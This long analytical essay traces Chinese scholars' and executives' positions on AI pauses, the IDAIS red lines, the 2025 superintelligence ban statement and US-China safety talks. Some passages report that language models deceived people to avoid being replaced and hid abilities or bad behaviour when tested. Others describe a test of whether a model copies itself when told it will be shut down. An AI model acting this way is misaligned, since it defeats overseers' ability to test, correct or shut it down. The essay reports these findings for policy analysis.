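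Among the American respondents, 51% supported a pause, compared with 33% of the Chinese. These figures are not directly comparable, because 29.51% of the Chinese sample answered that a pause would fail, an option the Americans did not have. Among those who took a side, 67% of the Americans and 52% of the Chinese supported a pause, a smaller gap.

The samples were also very different. Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,444 people from a paid online panel, who knew only that the survey was about "current attitudes" until they opened it. To estimate national opinion, the researchers adjusted the results to match the US adult population by age, sex, race, income, education and politics. Anyone who opened Zeng's questionnaire probably already cared about AI, and his team reported no such adjustment, so the Chinese figure describes only the 566 people who responded.

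Optimism about AI could account for some of the remaining gap. Only 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and those who did were especially likely to oppose a pause. The Chinese respondents were far more optimistic. In both countries, regulation was more popular than a pause. In the American poll, 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

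### Later polls

American polls have since continued to find support for slowing down. A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of US adults would support an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, though the institute has campaigned for such a pause. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February 2026, while 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly.

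It is unclear whether anyone has asked a large Chinese sample about a pause again, or about a ban on superintelligence. The Chinese figures that foreigners usually quote come from broader questions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places China among the countries most optimistic about AI. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, an essay on how to interpret such polls, the index puts the share of people who think AI does more good than harm at over 85% in China and under 45% in the United States. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives only 69%, citing a survey it does not name. The size of the gap suggests that the results depend heavily on the wording or on who answers.

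None of these numbers shows what people think of a pause, since most pause supporters in the 2023 survey also thought large models were good for society. The Asterisk essay traces Chinese enthusiasm for new technology partly to the 1990s, when state companies laid off tens of millions of workers and people learned to treat each new trend as their last chance to avoid being left behind. Someone with that experience might also call AI beneficial because they think it is coming anyway and are afraid of missing out. The 2023 respondents who said that nobody could really stop AI may have felt similarly, although many were probably just making a judgement about OpenAI and its competitors.

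A new poll would also have to account for views of the United States. *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), part of an annual survey series on foreign affairs by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, found that Chinese respondents believed Washington was trying to contain China's development but still supported trade with the United States. People who believe that might well answer differently about a pause in general than about one that Americans had proposed while their own companies were ahead.

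## From a general pause to red lines, 2023 to mid-2025

In October 2023, six months after his questionnaire, Zeng Yi signed another document about dangerous AI at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held at Ditchley Park near Oxford. The scientists there wanted governments to be able to shut down any AI system that crossed certain limits, whereas the March letter had asked for a pause of a fixed length. Three more Dialogues followed by July 2025, in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and their statements are probably the best evidence of what Chinese experts were willing to sign after the pause letter.

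### Ditchley Park and Beijing

Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The statement's only other signatories from Chinese institutions were Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives the text in English and Chinese.

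The signatories wanted developers to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. Governments would monitor large data centres and track accidents, and independent auditors would check the developers' security and the safety of their models. If a system crossed a "red line", its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy, but the signatories did not say what the red lines were.

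The Chinese text is slightly stricter than the English. In English, developers of the most advanced models "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross a red line, both during training and before release. In Chinese, they must prove this to obtain the regulator's approval, which is closer to a licensing system. Russell said in the press release that developers who could not show this "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the same text, but their own comments were about global cooperation and spending on safety research.

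Thirteen people from China signed the next statement, in Beijing in March 2024. They included the policy scholar Xue Lan, the former diplomat Fu Ying and Huang Tiejun, who had signed the pause letter. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, also signed, although Chinese executives had led the opposition to a pause a year earlier. The next day, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, though organisers tend to report such meetings favourably. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024) records that Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters three days before the Dialogue that "brakes should be checked before setting off".

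This time the signatories named five red lines, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Copying or improving itself.** No system should be able to do either unless people explicitly approve and help. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- **Seeking power.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
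- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

They also asked governments to start registering large training runs immediately and to deny world market access to countries whose AI rules failed an international audit.

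Both statements asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Doing so could have slowed AI development even if no system crossed a red line. For instance, a laboratory that spent 5% of a fixed budget on safety would have had to cut its other research by about 30%.

### How a red line works

A red line is a conditional halt, in which development continues until a test finds a prohibited capability. Developers and governments agree on which capability to prohibit, how to test for it, and what must happen if the test finds it.

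To test for self-copying, for example, evaluators could put a model on an isolated network with access to its own weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. They would give it a long task, tell it that its server was about to shut down, and watch whether it got a working copy of itself running on another machine. If it did so without anyone's approval or help, it would have crossed the first Beijing red line. Under the Ditchley Park statement, its operators would then have to shut it down and delete or disable any copies.

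The Beijing signatories asked for such tests but did not design any, so they left open whether a model crosses the line if it succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, or if it can copy itself from a carelessly run server but not from a well-guarded one. They also did not say whose approval counts. It could be a company's standing permission for its models to build their successors, or a request typed by an ordinary user.

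The statement also did not make clear who would do the testing. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers but did not say who would judge the proof, and their proposed international audit would examine countries' regulations rather than individual models. They expected registration to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", which suggests that each government would order its own companies to stop. But a government might hesitate to shut down its leading company's best model, and the main penalty proposed was the loss of foreign markets. The statement did not explain whether a halt would apply only to the model that failed or to every model trained in the same way, or what a developer would have to do to resume.

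Zeng, Guan and colleagues addressed part of this problem in a separate paper on existential risk. They proposed red lines that constrain "related AI actors" as well as the AI itself, so the rules at least identify somebody who has to obey them.

The pause letter avoided most of these difficulties by relying on limits on model size and time. Developers know roughly how large a model will be before training it, and enforcing a six-month limit doesn't require testing a model's capabilities. But a size limit stops large models even if they are harmless and misses dangerous small ones, and a time limit expires even if the problem hasn't been solved. Red lines target the danger directly, though evaluators can usually test a model only once it exists, when it may already have the dangerous capability.

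How much a red line would stop depends on what regulators accept as proof that a model won't cross it. The Beijing signatories gave "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs" as examples. In 2024 nobody could prove mathematically that a frontier model would never copy itself, so a regulator who insisted on such a proof would have halted frontier training at once, and probably for much longer than six months. A regulator who accepted a few days of testing would have stopped hardly anyone. Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore both sign the statement in good conscience, which may help explain why company executives signed it.

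### Venice and Shanghai

The third Dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, added some of the missing procedure. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng signed again, along with Zhipu chief scientist Tang Jie and researchers from Peking University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Gardels prints their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

Their main addition was the early-warning threshold, a level of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. A model that could complete most but not all of the steps needed to copy itself might be at this level. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is very unlikely to cause harm. States "could require that independent experts approve" this case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

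This was the closest the first three Dialogues came to proposing a pause, because it would hold up training before a model reached the red line and specified who would lift the hold. But the wording was cautious. The signatories wrote that states *should* make developers test their models, but only that they *could* make further training wait for approval. They also wanted an international body to ensure that every country adopted a few basic measures, including registration and "tripwires". They proposed funding safety research through independent global funds, which would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development.

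The fourth Dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, was mainly about deception. Yao had warned in June that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", according to MIRI. Deception is a serious problem for red lines because a model that can tell when evaluators are testing it might hide an ability and pass. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety organisation, notes that earlier statements had mostly described such risks as future ones.

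The signatories asked for rigorous testing before and after release, research on systems that are safe by design, and "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They did not ask anyone to shut down the systems that were already misbehaving, although this was an early opportunity to apply a red line to real models. The Beijing red line covered only consistent deception, so occasional deception in experiments may not have crossed it.

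Meanwhile, Chinese researchers were working on the tests. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework the same month. A technical report then assessed 18 leading models against the framework's red lines and early-warning indicators, which covered risks including self-copying and strategic deception. The laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's AI safety institute (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*), which made its results easier to compare with foreign ones. A laboratory can report that another company's model has failed, but it has no power to stop that model.

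Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed the London Declaration at the fifth Dialogue, held in London in 2026, which focused mainly on people using AI for cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### What the governance scholars said about slowing down

The computer scientists started the Dialogues, and China's governance scholars joined from the second meeting.

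| Signatory | Field | Ditchley Park 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Computer science | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Computer science | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | AI and AI ethics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xue Lan | Public policy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fu Ying | Diplomacy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gao Qiqi | Political science | No | No | No | Yes |

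*One of the organisers' lists leaves him out, but IDAIS names him as a signatory in another.

Xue and Fu missed the first meeting, so neither signed the demand to immediately shut down a system and all its copies. In their remarks from this period, they supported safety rules and international cooperation, but there is no sign that either called for AI development to slow down.

Xue came nearest to the pause letter's reasoning at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 24 March 2024, two weeks after signing the red lines. He listed several obstacles to governing AI, the first being that the technology moves faster than the rules, since every new law needs long deliberation. The pause letter had raised the same problem and called for slowing the technology down. In the China Development Research Foundation's summary of his talk, Xue also describes a "common ignorance", in which companies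 do not know what worries the government most and the government does not know what risks the technology may bring.

Xue preferred to speed up rulemaking. At a panel in Beijing the same month, he said governments have to promote AI and regulate its risks at the same time, like two wheels turning together (translated in Bit Wise, 2024, *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*). He wanted countries to agree as soon as possible on a global mechanism for preventing and controlling risk, but admitted this would be hard to put into practice.

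Fu gave her fullest account in Paris in February 2025, at a meeting held alongside the AI summit. She said China's regulations aimed to balance encouraging innovation with reducing risk. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* quotes her as saying that when development is fast, "risky stuff occurs", and that the Chinese "move faster" than the West "but it's full of problems". Supporters of a pause raise the same concern about speed, but Fu instead recommended open-source AI, which lets outsiders find and fix faults.

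Bengio, who was on the same panel, objected that criminals can misuse open models too. Open models also make red lines harder to enforce, because once a developer has published a model's weights, people all over the world can download them and no government can be sure of shutting down every copy. Fu's preference for openness is therefore hard to reconcile with the kind of shutdown that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had endorsed in 2023.

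Fu's main argument was about relations between governments. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together with everyone else. If the two countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand". In an article based on her Paris remarks, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), she called geopolitical interference a third level of concern about AI safety, after the risks of present applications and of future AI. She blamed American efforts to block China's technological progress for "poisoning the atmosphere".

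It follows that one country stopping alone would achieve little, but a joint halt could be worthwhile. Fu did not propose one, and thought the prospects for any cooperation were poor. Yet she had signed the Beijing statement, which cites cooperation by scientists and governments against nuclear catastrophe in the depths of the Cold War. That precedent suggests rivals can agree on limits because they fear the same thing, even while relations are bad.

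Xiao Qian, Fu's colleague at Tsinghua, also paired safety with development. In *AI全球治理,应追求“两翼齐飞”* (Xiao) ("Global AI governance should fly on two wings"), written for Chinese readers in mid-2024, she described China and other developing countries as still behind in core AI capabilities and short of computing power, data and talent. MIRI records that in April 2025 she argued that the two powers should build trust to "address the existential risks of AI". She seems to have taken the danger seriously while still wanting China to catch up, and a red line fits both concerns better than an immediate pause.

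### Whether the signatories speak for a small circle

These signatures probably do not represent Chinese AI as a whole. The same few people signed repeatedly, and the conveners presumably invited experts who were already worried. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent is on any of the four lists. The research community behind the signatories was also small. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, and 11 research groups had written a substantial portion of them.

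Several of the signatories also lead the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association is prestigious, but in October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues found that it had no dedicated staff or budget. They added that none of the Chinese companies that had signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them, so signing does not guarantee action. Foreign companies' compliance was also patchy.

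A more suspicious version of the objection is that Chinese experts talk about safety mainly to reassure foreigners. Logogram's writer thinks this is unlikely, because most of the remarks in the essay come from Chinese-language sources. Many were speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. The writer accepts that some experts may want to be seen as far-sighted, especially those who took up the subject recently and have said little of substance about it.

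The signatories' activities support this reply. Xue's school at Tsinghua published a Chinese translation of the *Science* article on extreme risks within a week, in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* ("Professor Xue Lan joins 25 experts in a major *Science* article"; Tsinghua SPPM, 2024). Xue also made his remark about two wheels in Chinese, on a panel for an audience in Beijing.

When signatories repeat their warnings at home, that is evidence that they are sincere, but warnings from scientists who did not sign are better evidence that the concern is more widely shared. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of neural networks while the machines were still rudimentary. Logogram reports that he wanted supervision at every stage of research, development and use. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Communist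 Party's Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at Shanghai's World AI Conference that July that AI that directs its own training could go beyond what people can predict or control. According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly about such risks before.

Concern about losing control extended beyond the Dialogues, but it is harder to find the same people telling Chinese audiences that companies should stop. Zhang Ya-Qin's essay of June 2024, *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), presents its governance recommendations as a way to help put AI into use everywhere. At the Beijing panel, Li Hang said his first reaction to Sora, OpenAI's new video generator, was that "we needed to do things quickly" because competition was so fierce. Zhang Hongjiang, who had twice signed statements asking for a third of research budgets to go to safety, reminded the same audience that AI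 might lead to human extinction and asked whether developers should therefore spend 10% or 15%.

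## The call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025 to April 2026

At least three prominent Chinese figures signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Zeng Yi and the policy scholar Xue Lan very probably signed it too. Most Chinese supporters of the 2023 pause letter were scientists and engineers, so Xue would be the first leading Chinese governance scholar to back one of these Western appeals.

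### Who signed

In the newsletter that announced the statement, the Future of Life Institute named Andrew Yao and "Peng Zhang" (Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI) among the notable signatories. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua also signed, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a South Korean news report from the day of the launch.

The evidence for the other two comes from Zeng. At a meeting in Washington in April 2026, he described the superintelligence statement as backed by Max Tegmark, "Professor Lan Xue, and me, all together", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. His English was a little garbled, but Xue was also taking part and did not correct him. Zeng explained why he supported the statement, but Xue did not, so Xue's support is harder to interpret.

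Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compares eight AI companies, and Zhang Peng is the only one of their chief executives who had signed the statement. Six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had. Nobody at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Meta or xAI had signed.

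Three weeks before the statement came out, reporters asked Zhang whether superintelligence would arrive by 2030. Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025) reports that he called the idea too vague to put a date on. He thought AI might surpass humans in some respects by then but would still fall short in many. The same day, his company released a new model, GLM-4.6, which a ban on superintelligence would not have affected.

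Neither the newsletter nor the South Korean report mentions Fu Ying or Gao Qiqi, who had signed the Shanghai statement on red lines three months earlier. They also omit Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua. But both sources name only a few celebrities, and Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Some of these scholars could have signed without attracting attention, and there is no evidence that any refused.

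### Zeng Yi's case for slowing down

On 9 January 2026, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, printed a conversation between Zeng and one of its commentators, Peng Fei, under the title *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"). China Daily published a shorter English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), on 12 February. Peng introduced the October statement as a call to *zanhuan* (暂缓), or put off for the time being, the development of superintelligence. The English editors wrote "prohibition" but added "temporary". Neither version mentions that Zeng supported the statement.

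Zeng first distinguished artificial general intelligence from superintelligence. Artificial general intelligence, as people now use the term, is an information-processing tool that approaches or matches human ability and has many good uses. Superintelligence would surpass humans in every respect and be close to a living thing. It would develop its own consciousness, and people would struggle to understand much of its thinking and behavior, let alone control it. He hoped it would be "super-altruistic", but nobody could rule out the opposite.

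This definition is more demanding than the statement's, which concerns only performance. A machine could outperform everyone at every task without being conscious, and it might be just as dangerous as a conscious one. Zeng's definition also makes the danger easier to dismiss for anyone who thinks machines will never have minds.

His evidence did not depend on consciousness, however. He told Peng that researchers had found leading language models deceiving people to avoid being replaced, and hiding bad behaviour when they detected a test. If general AI already did this, he argued, people had more reason to worry about superintelligence. The English excerpts omit this passage, although it contains the only experimental findings in the interview.

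Peng then raised an objection that Liang Zheng had made in 2023 using the history of car brakes and airbags. Earlier technologies had also caused upheaval, but the rules caught up and people ended up better off, so Peng asked why superintelligence should be different. Zeng answered that no earlier tool could think for itself or exceed human intelligence. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could make the difference catastrophic. It would also learn from the record of human bad behaviour on the internet. Zeng concluded that regulators had to prepare in advance rather than keep reacting to each problem as it appeared.

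Zeng was fairly confident that developers could handle ordinary harms, such as privacy leaks and false information, by repeatedly attacking their own models, fixing the weaknesses and testing again. But he expected reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of teaching a model human values, to fail for superintelligence. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Zeng did not explain in detail why this would stop working, but his definition suggests a reason. People can't reliably rate a plan they don't understand. A model that behaves well only when watched would also get good ratings, so training would reward the pretence.

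Zeng's alternative was for superintelligence to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself, so that it would be moral instead of merely obeying rules. He did not say how to achieve this or how anyone could verify it. A system that can fake good behaviour during a test could presumably fake empathy too. His alternative also differs from the October statement, which would keep the ban until scientists agree that superintelligence can be built "safely and controllably", because a superintelligence that is kind by its own choice might be safe without being controllable.

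In the last part of the conversation, Peng said that some developed countries were pressing the accelerator to the floor. Zeng replied that one country might be able to build the first superintelligence alone, but making it safe for everyone would take international cooperation, and the world needed an efficient and effective international body. He said that governments had a duty to prevent reckless development while there were no rules, "especially developed countries that have advanced technology". In English, this became "countries with advanced AI technologies", which could easily include China. The original wording refers mainly to the United States, since Chinese writers usually count China as a developing country.

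Zeng concluded that it was better to slow down slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush for quick results and lead humanity into irreversible danger. He did not propose a treaty, a date, a limit on training or a penalty. He recommended China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Foreign Ministry had published in October 2023. According to MIRI, that document already supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI, so Zeng's proposed body was close to official policy. He went further than that policy by saying openly that slower progress would be worth accepting and that developers should not weaken safeguards to make a model more capable.

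As with *China Daily*'s comment on the pause letter in 2023, the editors evidently found the view acceptable, but that does not mean the government shared it.

### The Capitol Hill meeting

Zeng and Xue repeated some of these ideas to an American audience that spring. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited them to a public discussion at the US Capitol with Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Zeng and Xue joined online at 7 a.m. on 30 April their time, the evening of 29 April in Washington, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

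Of the two, only Zeng spoke in favour of stopping anything. Referring to the October statement, he said "we should stop superintelligence" because there was no scientific evidence that anyone could keep such a system safe and no practical way of doing it. Later he said, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI." He thought developers had designed current AI badly, and that a scientific breakthrough might one day produce a super-altruistic version. So he supported a halt to superintelligence for now, but did not ask anyone to stop training or selling existing models.

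Zeng also told Sanders that a completely safe AI might be impossible, because the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing had shown that mathematics has limits. Their results are weaker than this suggests. Turing showed that no single procedure can answer certain questions about every possible program, but people can still prove things about a particular one. If Zeng is right anyway, a ban that lasted until scientists were certain AI was completely safe would never end. Zeng seems to have had a lower standard in mind, since he spoke of making AI as safe as possible "before we move up", but he did not say how much safety would be enough.

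Xue said that international efforts had been "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". He blamed geopolitics, uncertainty about the risks, and the slow rulemaking he had complained about in 2024. He wanted the United States and China to find "safe zones" for cooperation, where they would develop safety standards, technology and protocols. He objected to the idea that the two countries were in a race, and asked them to help poorer countries that might otherwise get nothing from AI. He did not mention a pause or a ban, even though Krueger told the meeting that countries needed to stop the race to superintelligence.

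When Sanders asked what China was doing, Xue described a system in which regulators act quickly, accept that their rules have gaps and fix them later. They work with companies to find risks, and reserve heavy punishment for clear dangers to the public. Such a system would fit poorly with a halt. It is close to Liang's view in 2023 and to the reactive approach that Zeng had criticised in January. The exception for clear dangers could cover superintelligence, but Xue did not make that connection.

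Broadband Breakfast reported that all four speakers thought the warnings of human extinction were not exaggerated, but the transcript supports this for only three, because Sanders asked Xue a different question. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), a summary by Xue's institute, I-AIIG, is a better source for his opinion. According to the summary, the speakers agreed that uncontrollable AI was plausible if nobody dealt with the problem, and that current assessments might underestimate the danger. The summary doesn't mention the October statement or a halt of any kind.

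The institute also published a transcript of Xue's answers, I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), which seems to follow his prepared notes. In it he calls AI a change that people must learn to "embrace", where Pekingnology's transcript has "cope with". The institute's version also includes a request for "protocols for emergencies", which is more specific than anything he said about protocols at the meeting.

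American critics objected mainly to the guests' nationality. Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". This was hardly a fair description of the meeting, where Xue described China's own rules and asked for joint work on standards, but Bessent wrote it before the meeting took place. Sanders did not ask for a ban afterwards either. His office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* urged Presidents Trump and Xi to let leading scientists share technical information and draw up "AI redlines", which is close to what Chinese and Western experts had jointly requested since 2023.

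### Whether superintelligence is a Western preoccupation

Some observers doubt that Chinese thinkers share this fear. In an Asia Times response to the October statement, Jan Krikke, a former correspondent in Japan, argued that Westerners have worried since the Enlightenment that unrestrained innovation ends in disaster, and that they also distrust the private companies that build AI. Chinese thought, he wrote, is shaped by Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism and treats intelligence as part of nature, not as a rival. In his view, Westerners therefore debate whether general AI should exist at all, while Chinese policymakers ask how it can serve social stability and productivity.

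Krikke is right that the signatories were mostly Western and that Chinese policy concentrates on using AI. But he does not mention Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin or any other Chinese signatory. The only Chinese thinker he quotes is Tu Weiming, a Confucian philosopher, on humanity's place in the universe. Zeng draws on the same traditions but reaches a different conclusion. He told Sanders that people now knew AI was dangerous and had to act accordingly, citing Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty Confucian philosopher who taught that knowledge and action belong together.

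Chinese scholars seem to make a narrower complaint, about the American idea of how to build advanced AI. The AI scientist Zhu Songchun told Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, that the contest over general AI was a technological competition but even more a struggle to control the narrative. He wanted China to look beyond large language models, which need enormous amounts of data and computing power, and to try approaches such as modelling human thought. Zhu said this nine months before the statement. He runs a programme to build general AI himself, so he is unlikely to think that only Americans care about it.

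Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering is more sceptical about current systems. In *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (China Daily, 2026), he describes large models as essentially language models that calculate the most probable output and lack genuine perception. Zeng has held much the same view of language models since 2023. He still wants a ban on superintelligence, although this view may lead others to expect it to be far away. In Washington he added that misplaced trust in language models could cause a catastrophe even without superintelligence.

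Chinese philosophers have also written about the subject for Chinese readers. In late 2025, Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University published *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the continuity theory of AI, and an ontological inquiry") in a leading social-science journal. He rejects the common picture of AI as a single tool that gradually improves from narrow AI to general AI and then to superintelligence. He sees several breaks along the way, including one where AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent. The article appeared in the journal's eleventh issue of the year, so he probably wrote it before the October statement. In July 2026 he led a Fudan report on risk and ethics "in the age of superintelligence", whose advisers, according to the university, included philosophers, lawyers and a specialist in technical standards.

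Interest extends beyond universities. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, examined 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. He found that 85% took no position on the essays and most engaged with them seriously. He estimates that two of the essays each reached more than a million readers in China. Only 43% of the Chinese pieces mentioned competition with the United States, although it was a central theme of all four essays.

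Duff's findings are evidence that Chinese readers do not find the subject foreign or silly. They do not show that readers agree with the essays, and the Chinese writers may only have been summarising a Western debate. State-affiliated media and think tanks paid little attention to the essays.

The difference is probably one of emphasis. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, an expert forum on Xi's July 2026 speech, one contributor thinks an essay in the Communist Party's top theory journal points to a broad definition of human control, which includes protecting people's judgement and power in a world full of AI. Western debates concentrate more on extinction. Someone who holds the broader view can also worry about superintelligence, but may see no reason to deal with it first.

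### What a ban would cost a country that is behind

A ban on superintelligence would not affect any existing model, so it looks easier for a country to accept than a pause. Whether a country would actually give up less under a ban depends on the kind of pause. Suppose the leading country's best models score 10 on some scale of ability and the follower's score 8. Both countries' models improve by two points a year, and superintelligence starts at 16.

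| Rule | Gap after one year | Gap after four years | Follower's score after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Everyone stops training | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Nobody trains above 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Ban on superintelligence (16) | 2 | 0 | 16 |

A complete stop is the worst rule for the follower, because it keeps the follower behind and denies it four years of better AI. The ban on superintelligence does not hold the follower back during those four years, and the follower catches up in the fourth because the leader had to stop a year earlier.

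A pause on AI above the leader's current level, which is roughly what the 2023 letter requested, would close the gap sooner. Even six months would halve it. But if the pause continued, the follower would be stuck at 10 when it could have reached 16. A government that mainly wants to catch up should therefore prefer this pause, and one that mainly wants the economic benefits of AI should prefer the ban. The Chinese executives who opposed the letter in 2023 were more worried about slower development, so they would probably have objected less to the ban.

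Having little to lose may help explain why Zhang Peng signed, and why Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin supported the ban when neither was prominent among the supporters of the 2023 pause. It cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek and Alibaba were in much the same position as Zhipu and their leaders did not sign. Yao had also become more outspoken about the danger by 2025.

The example assumes that both countries improve at the same speed. If the follower has fewer chips, it will take longer to reach the ceiling, and even when its models are equally good, it can run fewer copies of them. The leader might also pull further ahead before reaching 16 if its models became good enough to speed up its own research. Four years of an unrestricted race below the ceiling could then leave the follower much further behind than at the start.

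The ceiling would be hard to locate. The statement's definition would allow the system Zhang Peng expected by 2030, which would be better than people at some things and worse at many. As with red lines, nobody can test a model until it exists, so cautious regulators would have to stop training somewhere below the ceiling. If they set the limit at 14, the leader would reach it after two years and the follower after three, and companies would start losing models they had already planned to sell.

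## Terms for cooperation with the United States, mid-2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open government talks on AI. Their governments had held such talks only once before, in Geneva in May 2024. In June, the five essays in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), set out what the two sides could usefully discuss. None of the five writers proposed a pause, a ban on superintelligence or a cap on AI capabilities. They mostly wanted the two governments to warn each other about accidents, compare safety tests and agree to rule out a few uses of AI.

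At least two of the essays predate the agreement. Sun (2026), *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, first appeared on 13 May, the day Trump's visit began, and Xiao Qian's essay describes the visit as upcoming. The mood beforehand was competitive. Zhang (2026) recounts that in late April DeepSeek released its V4 model and Chinese regulators blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up of Chinese origin. Xiao and Sun therefore could not assume that the presidents would agree to talk about AI, which may be why both essays argue for such talks at such length.

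### Xiao, Sun and Lu

Xiao, the deputy director of CISS, thinks safety has become a neglected part of the relationship because Washington treats AI as a race. She had made a similar complaint on 12 May in *Beyond the AI Race: Reframing U.S.-China Relations in an Age of Uncertainty* (Xiao, 2026), which called the language of a race "a defining feature of bilateral discourse". In the collection she names AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological misuse as the two most worrying risks. Her most distinctive concern is that, as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to interpret, a government may not be able to tell whether a foreign system's behaviour is a malfunction or a deliberate attack.

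She recommends more expert talks on frontier AI, better communication about major incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI. Her condition is that Washington stop viewing every part of AI governance as a way to contain China. She sets no comparable condition for Beijing, which she describes as already open to dialogue, and she does not ask for the repeal of export controls.

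Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same centre, wants to build on the one firm agreement the two countries had, Xi and President Biden's affirmation in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. He wants to persuade Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle and then take it to the United Nations. He would also extend it to other strategic weapons, after unofficial talks on which ones to include. In English he writes of turning a bilateral understanding into a multilateral one. The Chinese edition of the collection goes further, calling for multilateral norms that are more "binding" (约束力).

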